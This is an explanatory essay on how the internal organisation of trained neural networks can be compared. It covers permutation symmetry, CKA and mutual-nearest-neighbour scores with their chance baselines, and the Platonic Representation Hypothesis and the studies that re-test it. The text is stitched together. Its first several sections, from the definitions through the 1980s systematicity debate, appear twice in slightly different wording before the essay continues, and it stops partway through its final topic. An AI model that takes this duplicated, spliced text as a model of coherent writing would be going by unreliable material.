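# The internal organisation of trained neural networks: what is general, what comes from the data, and what training history explains

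## What is the internal organisation of a trained network, and how can two networks be compared?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, sometimes hundreds of billions. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them so that the network can, for example, classify photographs or continue a text. Training also gives the network an internal organisation, meaning that certain patterns of activity correspond to certain properties of the input, and certain groups of parts carry out recognisable steps of a computation.

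Researchers disagree about how much of a trained network's internal organisation they can describe without mentioning the particular training data. Some of it may follow from the network's design, its learning rule, or the structure of the world that the data record. Other parts may depend on the training examples, their order, and the network's random starting point. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, because "independent of the training data" has several meanings and a network's training history can matter to its current organisation in several ways.

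### Neurons, weights and activations

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a weight, a positive or negative number that gives its strength. A neuron multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. The function's result is the neuron's activation, which passes to the neurons of the next layer, until the last layer gives the network's output. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Engineers choose the number of layers, their widths and their connections before training, and this fixed design is called the architecture. Training changes the weights. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

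A hidden layer with 500 neurons turns each input into a list of 500 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 500-dimensional space. This list is the layer's representation of the input. The distances and directions among the points for different inputs make up the representational geometry. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, often as a direction in this space, and it need not have its own neuron. For example, NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg described in 1987, turned written English into speech sounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, consonants and vowels corresponded to different patterns of activity across all of NETtalk's hidden units, and neither category had its own unit.

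A mechanism, or circuit, is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as picking the larger of two numbers. From here on, "internal organisation" means representations, features and mechanisms, and the relations among them.

### What a training history contains

In the simplest kind of training, a program sets the weights to random values, then repeatedly feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The measure of error is called the objective, and the rule that turns errors into weight changes is called the optimiser. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how this works for large language models. The objective is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, over billions of steps, and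 developers often add further stages with other objectives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rank the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict the rankings, then use its scores to adjust the first model's weights.

A network's training history consists of its starting weights, the training data and their order, the objective, and the steps the optimiser took to reach the final weights. A number called the random seed determines the random elements, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. To study the process afterwards, researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints.

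*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists five conditions of training: the data distribution, the number of training examples, the class of models, the objective and the training procedure. Fixing all five determines a probability distribution over networks, and each training run draws one network from it. Convergence is the tendency of separately trained networks to acquire similar internal organisation. It therefore concerns many possible runs, and a single pair of similar networks is weak evidence for it.

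### Three readings of "independent of the training data"

On the strictest reading, a structure is *independent of any data*, meaning the network would have it after training on any dataset, even pure noise. For example, a convolutional network, which is designed for images, applies the same small group of weights at every position in the picture. The architecture imposes this repetition, so the network has it after any training.

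A weaker claim is that a structure is *independent of the sample*, meaning that the network would have it after training on any sufficiently rich data from the same world. Two networks trained on separate collections of photographs may both develop edge detectors, since photographs of nearly anything contain edges, while a network trained on white noise may develop none. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2015 experiment of this kind by Lenc and Vedaldi, which joined part of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, to part of a network trained on Places-365, a collection of scenes, with a small trained layer as an adapter between them. The combined network still performed well. Huh and colleagues take this to illustrate "a level of data independence", but both collections are photographs of the same visual world,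 so the result concerns the choice of sample and does not test the strict reading.

Finally, a structure can be *independent in form*, meaning that its general form is the same for all data while its content varies. For example, suppose a purely linear network has to squeeze its input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it with the smallest squared error. The best solution is to keep the directions along which the data vary most, whether the data are faces, share prices or rainfall. We can therefore state the form of the solution in advance, but we need the data to find the directions.

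Structure that is independent of any data is also independent of the sample and independent in form, but neither of those implies independence of any data. The three claims need different experiments. Testing independence of any data requires training on sources, including noise, that have nothing in common. Testing independence of the sample requires only separate samples from one source. Testing independence in form requires writing down the rule and checking that it predicts the right content for each data set. Any of the three may result from an inductive bias, which is a tendency of an architecture or learning rule to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

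### Three roles for training history

Two networks with the same architecture and the same final training conditions can still differ because they started from different weights or were trained on the data in a different order. Dependence on the order or route of training is called path dependence. Researchers look for it by training several networks and comparing them.

Training history may also explain why a network is organised as it is, and it may determine what the network's internal states represent. If it does determine this, the same pattern of activation would represent different things in networks with different histories.

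Training history can explain a network's organisation without leaving differences between finished networks, and it can leave differences that explain almost nothing. Suppose that every run, whatever its seed, passes through the same early stage, and that the final organisation could not form without it. The history then explains something about all the finished networks, even though they do not differ. Suppose instead that the seed determines whether neuron 12 or neuron 40 responds to edges. History has then left a difference, but one that tells us almost nothing about how the network handles images. History may also matter to what a network's states represent. Imagine two networks with identical weights, one trained on photographs of dogs and the other produced by chance by a random number generator. No measurement on the finished networks could distinguish them, but theories of representation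 differ on whether the second network's states represent dogs.

### Where the question came from

Connectionism is the movement in cognitive science that hopes to explain mental abilities with neural networks. In the 1980s, its opponents raised a version of the present question, starting from a distinction between a mind's fixed functional architecture and the knowledge it acquires. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that human thought is systematic: anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". If the mind is a symbol processor that builds the meaning of a sentence from its parts, it has both abilities by design. In 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin granted that one can train a network to handle both sentences, but argued that one can equally train it to handle the first without the second. They concluded that when a network is systematic, the explanation is its training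 rather than its architecture.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. Chalmers objected in 1993 that the argument proves too much, since it would also apply to networks that implement a symbol processor and would make systematic thought impossible for a brain, which is itself a network. Aizawa and others pointed out that a classical symbol processor does not guarantee systematic thought either, because it could accept one sentence and fail on the other if its rules were odd enough. The second reply seems stronger to me because it applies to any architecture that leaves room for learning or programming.

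## What is the internal organisation of a trained network, and how can two networks be compared?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, sometimes hundreds of billions. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them so that the network can perform a task, such as classifying photographs or continuing a text. Training also gives the network an internal organisation, in which certain patterns of activity correspond to certain properties of the input, and certain groups of parts carry out recognisable steps of a computation.

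Researchers disagree about how much of a trained network's internal organisation they can describe without mentioning its particular training data. Some of that organisation may follow from the network's design, its learning rule, or the structure of the world that the data record. Other parts may depend on which examples were used in training, their order, and the random starting point. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, because "independent of the training data" has several meanings and a network's training history can affect its current organisation in several ways.

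### Neurons, weights and activations

A network consists of simple units, or neurons, joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that gives its strength. A neuron multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which passes to the neurons of the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces the network's output. The layers between the input and the last layer are called hidden layers. Before training, engineers choose the network's architecture, which is the number of layers, their widths and their connections. Training changes the weights but not the architecture. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations vary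 with the input.

A hidden layer with 500 neurons turns each input into a list of 500 numbers, or a point in a 500-dimensional space. This pattern of activation is the layer's representation of the input. The distances and directions among the points for different inputs make up the representational geometry. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, often as a direction in this space, and it need not have its own neuron. For example, NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg described in 1987, turned written English into speech sounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, consonants and vowels corresponded to different patterns of activity across all of NETtalk's hidden units, and neither category had a unit of its own.

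A mechanism, or circuit, is a set of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation, such as picking the larger of two numbers. A network's internal organisation consists of its representations, features and mechanisms, and the relations among them.

### What a training history contains

In the simplest kind of training, a program first sets the weights to random values. It then feeds in one example at a time, compares the output with the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The measure of error is called the objective, and the rule that turns errors into weight changes is called the optimiser. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how this works for large language models, where the objective is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, over billions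 of steps. Developers often add further stages with other objectives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, and the developers train a second model to predict the rankings, then use its scores to further adjust the first model's weights.

A network's training history consists of its starting weights, the training data and their order, the objective, and the steps the optimiser took to reach the final weights. A number called the random seed fixes the random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. To study the process later, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

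*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists five conditions of training: the distribution from which the data come, the number of training examples, the class of models, the objective and the training procedure. Fixing all five determines a probability distribution over networks, and each training run draws one network from it. Convergence is the tendency of separately trained networks to acquire similar internal organisation. Because it concerns many possible runs, a single pair of similar networks is weak evidence for it.

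### Three readings of "independent of the training data"

In the strictest sense, a structure is *independent of any data* if the network would have it after training on any dataset, even pure noise. For example, a convolutional network, which is designed for images, applies the same small group of weights at every position in the picture. The architecture imposes this repetition, so the network has it after any training.

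A weaker claim is that a structure is *independent of the sample*, meaning that the network would develop it after training on any sufficiently rich data from the same world. Two networks trained on separate collections of photographs may both develop edge detectors, since photographs of nearly anything contain edges, while a network trained on white noise may develop none. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2015 experiment of this kind by Lenc and Vedaldi. It used a small trained layer to connect part of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, to part of a network trained on Places-365, a collection of scenes. The combined network still performed well. Huh and colleagues take this to illustrate "a level of data independence", but both collections are photographs of one visual world, so the result concerns the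 choice of sample and does not test the strict reading.

Finally, a structure can be *independent in form*, meaning that its form is the same for all data while its content varies. For example, suppose a purely linear network has to pass its input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it with the smallest squared error. The best solution keeps the directions along which the data vary most, whether the data are faces, share prices or rainfall. The form of the solution is therefore known in advance, but the directions themselves have to be computed from the data.

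Structure that is independent of any data is also independent of the sample and independent in form, but the reverse is not true. The three claims need different experiments. Testing whether structure is independent of any data requires training on sources that have nothing in common, including noise. Testing independence of the sample requires only separate samples from one source. Testing independence in form requires writing down the rule and checking that it predicts the right content for each data set. Any of the three may result from an inductive bias, a tendency of an architecture or learning rule to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

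### Three roles for training history

Training history may leave differences in the finished network. Two networks with the same architecture and final training conditions can still differ because they started from different weights or were trained on the data in a different order. Dependence on the order or route of training is called path dependence. Researchers look for it by training several networks and comparing them.

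Training history may also explain why a network is organised as it is, and it may determine what the network's internal states represent. In that case, the same pattern of activation would stand for different things in networks with different histories.

These roles of training history are distinct. Suppose that every run, whatever its seed, passes through the same early stage, and that the final organisation could not form without it. The history then explains something about all the finished networks, even though they do not differ. Now suppose that the seed determines whether neuron 12 or neuron 40 responds to edges. History has then left a difference between the networks, but that difference explains almost nothing about how they handle images. Finally, imagine two networks with identical weights, one trained on photographs of dogs and the other produced by chance by a random number generator.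 No measurement on the finished networks could distinguish them, but whether the second network's states represent dogs depends on the theory of representation.

### Where the question came from

In the 1980s, critics of connectionism, the movement in cognitive science that hopes to explain mental abilities with neural networks, raised a version of this question. They distinguished a mind's functional architecture, which stays fixed, from the knowledge it acquires. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". If the mind is a symbol processor that builds the meaning of a sentence from its parts, its architecture explains why the two abilities occur together. In 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin granted that one can train a network to be systematic, but argued that one can equally train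 it to recognise one of these sentences and not the other. They concluded that when a network is systematic, its training explains this and its architecture does not.

Chalmers objected in 1993 that the argument would apply even to networks that implement a symbol processor, and would make systematic thought impossible for a brain, which is itself a network. Aizawa and others pointed out in 1997 that a classical symbol processor doesn't guarantee systematic thought either, since with suitably odd rules it too could accept one sentence and fail on the other. Aizawa's reply is broader because it applies to any architecture that allows programming or learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also concludes that no kind of architecture will settle the matter by itself.

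Millière and Buckner make a corresponding claim about language models. They write that many debates about what networks can do "cannot be settled *a priori* by considering general characteristics of untrained models". Knowing the architecture, objective, size and training data is often not enough, and one has to examine the trained network's behaviour and inner workings. They are arguing against the view that a language model cannot have some ability because it merely predicts the next token, which they compare to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. Their claim is about abilities, so much of a network's organisation might still be predictable from its design, but one would have to examine trained networks to find out.

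Philosophers recognised early the problem of comparing the insides of two networks. Some connectionists held that an activation pattern gets its meaning from its similarities to other patterns, so two people share a concept if their patterns are similar. Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that brains differ in their number of neurons and in how those neurons are connected. It is simple to define a similarity between two networks with the same number of units. The harder problem is how to define one for networks of different designs.

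### Why a match neuron by neuron fails

In fact the difficulty arises even between networks of exactly the same design. Take a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(2a − b)
h₂ = ReLU(a + 3b)
output = 5h₁ − 4h₂

For a = 3 and b = 1 the hidden activations are 5 and 6, and the output is 25 − 24 = 1. Now let the two hidden neurons trade places and take their connections with them:

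h₁ = ReLU(a + 3b)
h₂ = ReLU(2a − b)
output = −4h₁ + 5h₂

The activations are now 6 and 5, and the output is again 1. The two networks also give the same output for every other input, because the order of a sum makes no difference. But all six weights have changed, from 2, −1, 1, 3, 5, −4 to 1, 3, 2, −1, −4, 5, so someone comparing the lists entry by entry would conclude that the networks have nothing in common. Averaging the lists entry by entry produces a third network, whose output for the original input is 5.5 instead of 1.

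A layer of ten neurons can be reordered, along with its weights, in about 3.6 million ways without changing the network's function, and this number grows factorially with width. With ReLU, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it also leaves the function unchanged. When the starting weights are random, training is no more likely to produce one order than another. There is therefore "no natural correspondence between hidden neurons across different neural networks" (*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2020).

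The swap does not change the distances between points in the hidden layer. In the original network, the input (3, 1) sits at (5, 6) and the input (1, 0) at (2, 1). After the swap they sit at (6, 5) and (1, 2), and the distance between them is still √34, about 5.8. Laakso and Cottrell used this in 2000 to answer Fodor and Lepore. They compared the distances between activation patterns within one network with the corresponding distances within the other, so the networks could have different numbers of neurons. Networks with different structures trained on the same task were strongly similar by this measure, and Churchland relied on this result to defend similarity-based meaning.

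The philosophical dispute continued. Calvo Garzón replied in 2003 that two people know very different things about their grandmothers, so their patterns for "grandmother" should be far apart on any such measure. Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similarity could ever determine what a word refers to. Researchers have nonetheless long used the idea to compare networks.

### CKA and mutual nearest neighbours

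Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment, or CKA, as a similarity score for networks. One feeds the same *n* inputs to both networks and records one layer of each. The activations of one layer form a table X with a row for each input and a column for each neuron; the other layer gives a table Y. After subtracting from every column its mean, one computes

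CKA(X, Y) = ‖Y′X‖² / (‖X′X‖ ‖Y′Y‖)

Here X′ is X with rows and columns exchanged, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of Y′X measures how much one neuron of the second network varies together with one neuron of the first, so the numerator combines the shared variation over all pairs of neurons. The denominator scales the score to between 0 and 1. We can get the same score by computing the inner product of every pair of inputs within each network and then measuring how well the two tables of inner products agree, so we don't have to match neurons. If each layer has a single neuron, CKA is the squared correlation coefficient.

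CKA ignores rotations and reflections of the activation space, including swaps of neurons, and changes of overall scale, but it responds when one direction stretches relative to another. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because they proved that a score which ignores every invertible linear change cannot distinguish between layers at all once a layer has as many neurons as there are inputs and its activations are linearly independent. They also tested the scores on ten convolutional networks with the same architecture and different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the layer in the same position. They found the right layer 99.3% of the time with CKA, and between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time with five scores based on canonical correlation analysis, an older method that discounts most stretching.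 The contrast was much weaker on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, where all the scores passed the test.

The drawback of this sensitivity is that CKA gives more weight to directions with higher variance. If two networks share only their main direction, and each has one further direction with a hundredth of the variance, CKA is 10,000/10,001, although each network encodes a feature that the other lacks. CKA can also understate similarity. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that unequal scaling, duplicated features and redundant features all affect the raw score, so networks that match exactly after correcting for these differences may not score high.

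Huh and colleagues rely mainly on mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, they list the *k* inputs whose representations are closest to its own in the first network, then do the same for the second. The score is the share of neighbours common to both lists, averaged over all inputs. It depends only on which inputs are in the lists, not on how far away they are, how they rank, or how the rest of the space is laid out.

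A toy example shows how far the two scores can diverge. Each network has a single hidden neuron, so it represents each input as one number, and there are eight inputs, A to H.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 100 | 101 | 103 | 104 |
| Network 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 100 | 103 | 101 | 104 |
| Network 3 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 40 | 41 | 60 | 61 |
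| Network 4 | 20 | 21 | 60 | 61 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 41 |

Networks 1 and 2 share the same broad division into two groups but have no nearest neighbours in common. Their CKA is 0.999 and their neighbour score for k = 1 is 0. Networks 3 and 4 have the same four close pairs but arrange the pairs differently, which gives a CKA of practically 0 and a neighbour score of 1. Shi and colleagues rank such criteria by strength. If all distances are exactly the same in two networks, all neighbours must be the same too, while a distortion that keeps the order of the distances does not change the neighbours but can lower CKA. The implication from distances to neighbours requires exact agreement, so it does not apply to networks 1 and 2, whose CKA is only 0.999.

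The same *k* also makes for a finer comparison in a larger set of inputs, since ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the nearest 0.01% of 100,000.

### Geometry and mechanism

Both scores compare where inputs end up in activation space. They do not measure how the network got them there or what later layers do with them. For example, two small networks can both return the larger of two non-negative numbers *a* and *b*. One computes ReLU(a − b) in its first hidden neuron, carries *b* in the second and adds the two. The other computes ReLU(b − a) in its first, carries *a* in the second and adds them. Their outputs are always identical, but setting the first hidden neuron to zero makes the first network return *b* and the second return *a*, so their mechanisms differ. A third network could have the same hidden layer as the first but an output that depends only on the second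 neuron. CKA between those two hidden layers would be exactly 1, even though the networks compute different functions.

Comparing mechanisms therefore requires changing or removing a component and observing the effect on the output. This is slow because it also requires a hypothesis about what the component does. CKA yields a number for any two layers of any two networks, which makes it tempting to use as a substitute. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) applied CKA to recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, and found that they grouped by architecture on each of three tasks. Such a grouping shows that the networks' geometries differ, but not whether their computations do.

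### What unrelated networks score

A similarity score means little unless we know what score two unrelated networks would get. For CKA, that baseline depends heavily on width. Let X and Y be independent *n* × *d* matrices whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the data are isotropic (no direction stands out).

- Y′X has d² entries, each a sum of *n* products of unrelated numbers. The products average out to zero, but the expected square of each sum is *n*. The numerator ‖Y′X‖² is therefore about nd².
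- X′X has *d* entries on its diagonal, each about *n*, whose squares add up to about dn². Its other entries, roughly d² of them, have expected square *n* and contribute about nd². So ‖X′X‖² is about nd(n + d), and the same goes for Y.
- The ratio is nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d/(n + d).

For two tables of pure noise, each with *n* inputs and *d* neurons, the chance level of CKA is *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons, this is 100/1,100, or 0.09. With 4,000 neurons, a common width in large language models, it is 4,000/5,000, or 0.8, and getting it back down to 0.09 would take 40,000 inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes an approximation for tables of unequal width. When the widths are equal, it matches this formula except for a stray 1 in the denominator. *Revisiting the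 Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives the chance level as growing like *d*/*n*, which is right only when *d* is far smaller than *n*. With 4,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, *d*/*n* is 4, but CKA cannot exceed 1.

Real activations are not isotropic, which usually lowers the chance level. When the directions have unequal variances, the same calculation applies with *d* replaced by an effective number of dimensions, which is the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. A layer of 4,000 neurons with an effective dimension of 50 has a chance level of about 0.05. Consistent with this, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that the bias of a popular CKA estimator grows with the intrinsic dimensionality of the representation. The figure of 0.8 therefore shows how high the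 chance level can be at that width, and one cannot simply subtract it from a published score.

The expected mutual nearest-neighbour score for two unrelated networks, by contrast, does not depend on their width. An input's *k* neighbours in the second network are then a random choice from the other n − 1 inputs, so each of its *k* neighbours in the first network is among them with probability k/(n − 1). This is also the expected score. For k = 10 and n = 1,000, it is 10/999, or about 0.01.

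Murphy and colleagues show how the inflation of CKA affects real comparisons. They compared the layers of two image networks with brain recordings from people who had looked at the same pictures, then shuffled the recordings to pair each picture with the response to a different one. Shuffling lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and not at all for magnetoencephalography. A debiased version of CKA, which removes the contribution of each input's inner product with itself, gave zero for shuffled and random data and a small positive value only for the correctly paired fMRI recordings.

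Gröger and colleagues use the shuffle as a general correction. They shuffle the pairing of inputs many times, record the scores, and take a high percentile of them as the threshold τ. The calibrated score is (observed − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the observed score is below the threshold, so a raw CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.81 becomes 0.21. They also prove that the inflation persists when the similarity is real. In their example, two representations share part of their signal and have a true CKA below 1, but with the number of inputs held fixed, the measured CKA tends to 1 as the width grows.

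Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 32-layer networks give 1,024 pairs, and the highest of that many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Researchers can correct for this by repeating the whole search on shuffled data and comparing the highest score from the real data with the highest from the shuffled data, as Gröger and colleagues did when they re-tested the claim that networks converge.

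## Do networks trained on different data converge on the same representations?

The claim that Gröger and colleagues re-tested grew out of a narrower one. Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked in *Convergent Learning* (2015) whether different neural networks learn the same representations. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), their work and several later studies found that networks with different starting weights often develop features with similar functions. But networks that differ only in their starting weights were trained on the same data, so their similarity can't show whether different data would have led to the same features.

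Later experiments varied more than the starting weights. Lenc and Vedaldi combined two networks trained on different photographs, and Huh and colleagues list several other examples. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that networks trained without human labels fit together well with networks trained on labels. Moschella and colleagues (2022) connected the first half of a network trained on English to the second half of one trained on French without training an adapter between them. They did this by describing each text by its similarities to a fixed set of reference texts. Dravid and colleagues (2023) found individual neurons that respond to the same pattern across a range of vision models, and called them "Rosetta Neurons".

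In a larger comparison of their own, Huh and colleagues sorted 78 vision models by performance on a range of visual tasks, then computed the average mutual nearest-neighbour score among models of similar ability. The stronger models resembled one another more closely than the weaker ones did. Because the models differed in architecture, objective and training data, the comparison doesn't show which of these the stronger models had in common.

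### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues based the Platonic Representation Hypothesis on these observations. The hypothesis is that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Here the shadows are photographs and texts, and the real things are the events that produced them.

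The hypothesis claims that capable networks come to represent their inputs in similar ways, and that their common representation reflects the world that produced the data. The first claim could be true without the second, since all networks might distort that world in the same way. Nearly all the measurements concern the first claim.

The hypothesis also interests people who work on AI safety. *An Ontology of Representations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, connects it to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the world has natural categories which any sufficiently capable learner will discover. If that were true, the concepts inside an AI system would resemble human ones, and researchers could use a shared set of concepts to interpret different systems instead of deciphering each one separately.

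In the main experiment, Huh and colleagues gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. They then checked whether each image's ten nearest neighbours corresponded to its caption's ten nearest neighbours. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models, in a roughly linear relation. Better vision models also agreed more with the language models. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or captions, also scored higher on a test of common sense.

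The highest neighbour score was 0.16, meaning that the two networks shared fewer than two of ten neighbours on average. That is still well above the 0.01 or so expected from unrelated networks. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference. Some of it may come from the captions, which leave out most of what is in an image. In a separate test, scores fell when a language model shortened very detailed captions. The vision model CLIP scored higher than the others, but its training included captions, so its agreement with language models is weaker evidence for the hypothesis.

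### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness alone, but one that must also name animals and judge distances needs a representation that supports all three tasks. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text amounts to a very large set of tasks. Second, if there is one best representation, large networks can all reach it, while small networks may lack the capacity to express it and settle on different substitutes. Third, deep networks have a simplicity bias. A large network could fit its data in countless ways, but it tends towards simple fits, partly because developers penalise large weights and partly because of how training works.

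The argument from many tasks is weaker than it looks, because tasks constrain a network's outputs but leave its hidden layers much freedom. For example, scaling up a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias, and scaling down its outgoing weights to compensate, leaves every output unchanged. Yet it can make that neuron dominate the distances between inputs in its layer, so that many inputs have new nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks can compute the same function with different representations, and they rely on simplicity bias to exclude the needlessly complicated ones. But which solution is simple depends on the architecture and the learning rule. Convergence that came from simplicity bias would therefore be partly due to the networks' similar design, as well as to the world.

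### A possible end point

Huh and colleagues also propose a candidate for the representation on which networks converge. They imagine a simplified world made of separate events, in which each event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones. A contrastive learner is a network that receives two observations and has to decide whether they occurred close together in time or come from unrelated moments. By Bayes' rule, the ideal log odds for "close together" are

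log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a pair of nearby observations consists of *a* and *b*, and P(a) and P(b) are the overall probabilities of each. The logarithm is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. Suppose gulls make up 2% of all observations and the sea 10%, and that 1% of nearby pairs consist of a gull followed by the sea. If the two were unrelated, such pairs would make up 0.2%. The ratio is 5 and the PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. Unrelated things have a PMI of 0, and things that occur together less often than they would by chance have a negative PMI.

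The learner computes its log odds as the inner product of its representations of *a* and *b*, so successful training makes the inner product of every pair equal to its PMI plus a constant. In the simplified world, images and sentences correspond one to one with events. An image of a gull is therefore exactly as frequent as the sentence about it, and images and sentences have the same PMI table. The inner products of an image network and a text network would then agree up to a constant, which cancels when one computes distances. The two networks would agree on every distance, and both CKA and the neighbour score would be 1.

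The rule that similarity equals PMI is the same for all data, but the PMI table depends on the data, so two networks arrive at the same geometry only if their data sets have the same co-occurrences. As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues computed one arrangement of colours from how often the colours occur together in small photographs, and another from language models. Both roughly matched CIELAB, a standard map of how similar colours look to people.

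Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise four difficulties for PMI as the end point:

- The PMI table may differ between training sets and between modalities.
- Representations have at most a few thousand dimensions, while the table covers billions of items. The two can only match if the table has a much simpler structure than its size suggests, and Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence that it does.
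- Contrastive models such as CLIP also learn a scaling factor for their inner products during training, and this changes the optimal geometry.
- Most language models and many vision models are not contrastive learners, so the derivation doesn't cover them.

Huh and colleagues present PMI as only one candidate, and they state that the argument strictly holds only when image and text carry the same information. A photograph of an eclipse and a sentence about it carry different information. The derivation therefore shows how convergence could happen, but it gives little reason to expect networks trained on real images and texts to agree on all distances.

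### Translation without paired data

If two networks arrange their inputs in the same way, it should be possible to translate between them without knowing which points correspond. In 2025, Jha and colleagues did this for embedding spaces (the spaces in which networks represent their inputs). They relied on cycle consistency, which requires that a point translated into the other space and back returns to where it started. This condition alone cannot guarantee a correct translation, because a translator that swapped cats and dogs in both directions would also satisfy it. Finding the right translation also depends on the inputs being arranged somewhat similarly in the two spaces.

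Koepke, Zverev and colleagues object in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that results of this kind come from restricted settings. For instance, Schnaus and colleagues matched images with words without paired data, but on collections with only a hundred categories. Matching so few categories requires the two spaces to share a broad layout, but is weak evidence that they agree on finer details. A learned translator can also stretch or bend a space, so successful translation doesn't show that distances in the two spaces agree.

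### Neighbours survive the correction for chance

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment on images and captions with their correction for chance, using 1,024 pairs and 204 combinations of a vision model with a language model. Layer widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number, a range in which uncorrected CKA is seriously inflated. They took the best-matching pair of layers for each combination, as Huh and colleagues had done, and corrected for this search too.

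To measure the trend, Gröger and colleagues correlated each score with the ranking of the language models by ability. For CKA, the correlation fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 after it. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of points can be rotated onto another, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. A correlation of 0.45 means some trend may remain in CKA, although they find no systematic increase with model size. CKA and mutual nearest neighbours differed in a similar way for videos and text, though only the larger video models showed a clear trend in the neighbour score.

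The loss of the CKA trend weakens the original evidence only a little, because Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA and relied on nearest-neighbour comparisons instead. It matters more for the end point they proposed. If the networks' inner products all approached the same PMI table, the networks should also become more similar on CKA.

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether networks agree on short distances, using a version of CKA that counts only inputs that lie close together. They found no agreement beyond chance. So the networks agree to some extent on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. They call this weaker form of convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle.

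*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper introduces a score that is meant to be global but ignores exact distances. The method links each network's inputs into a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every input to every other, directly or indirectly. A tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks have in common.

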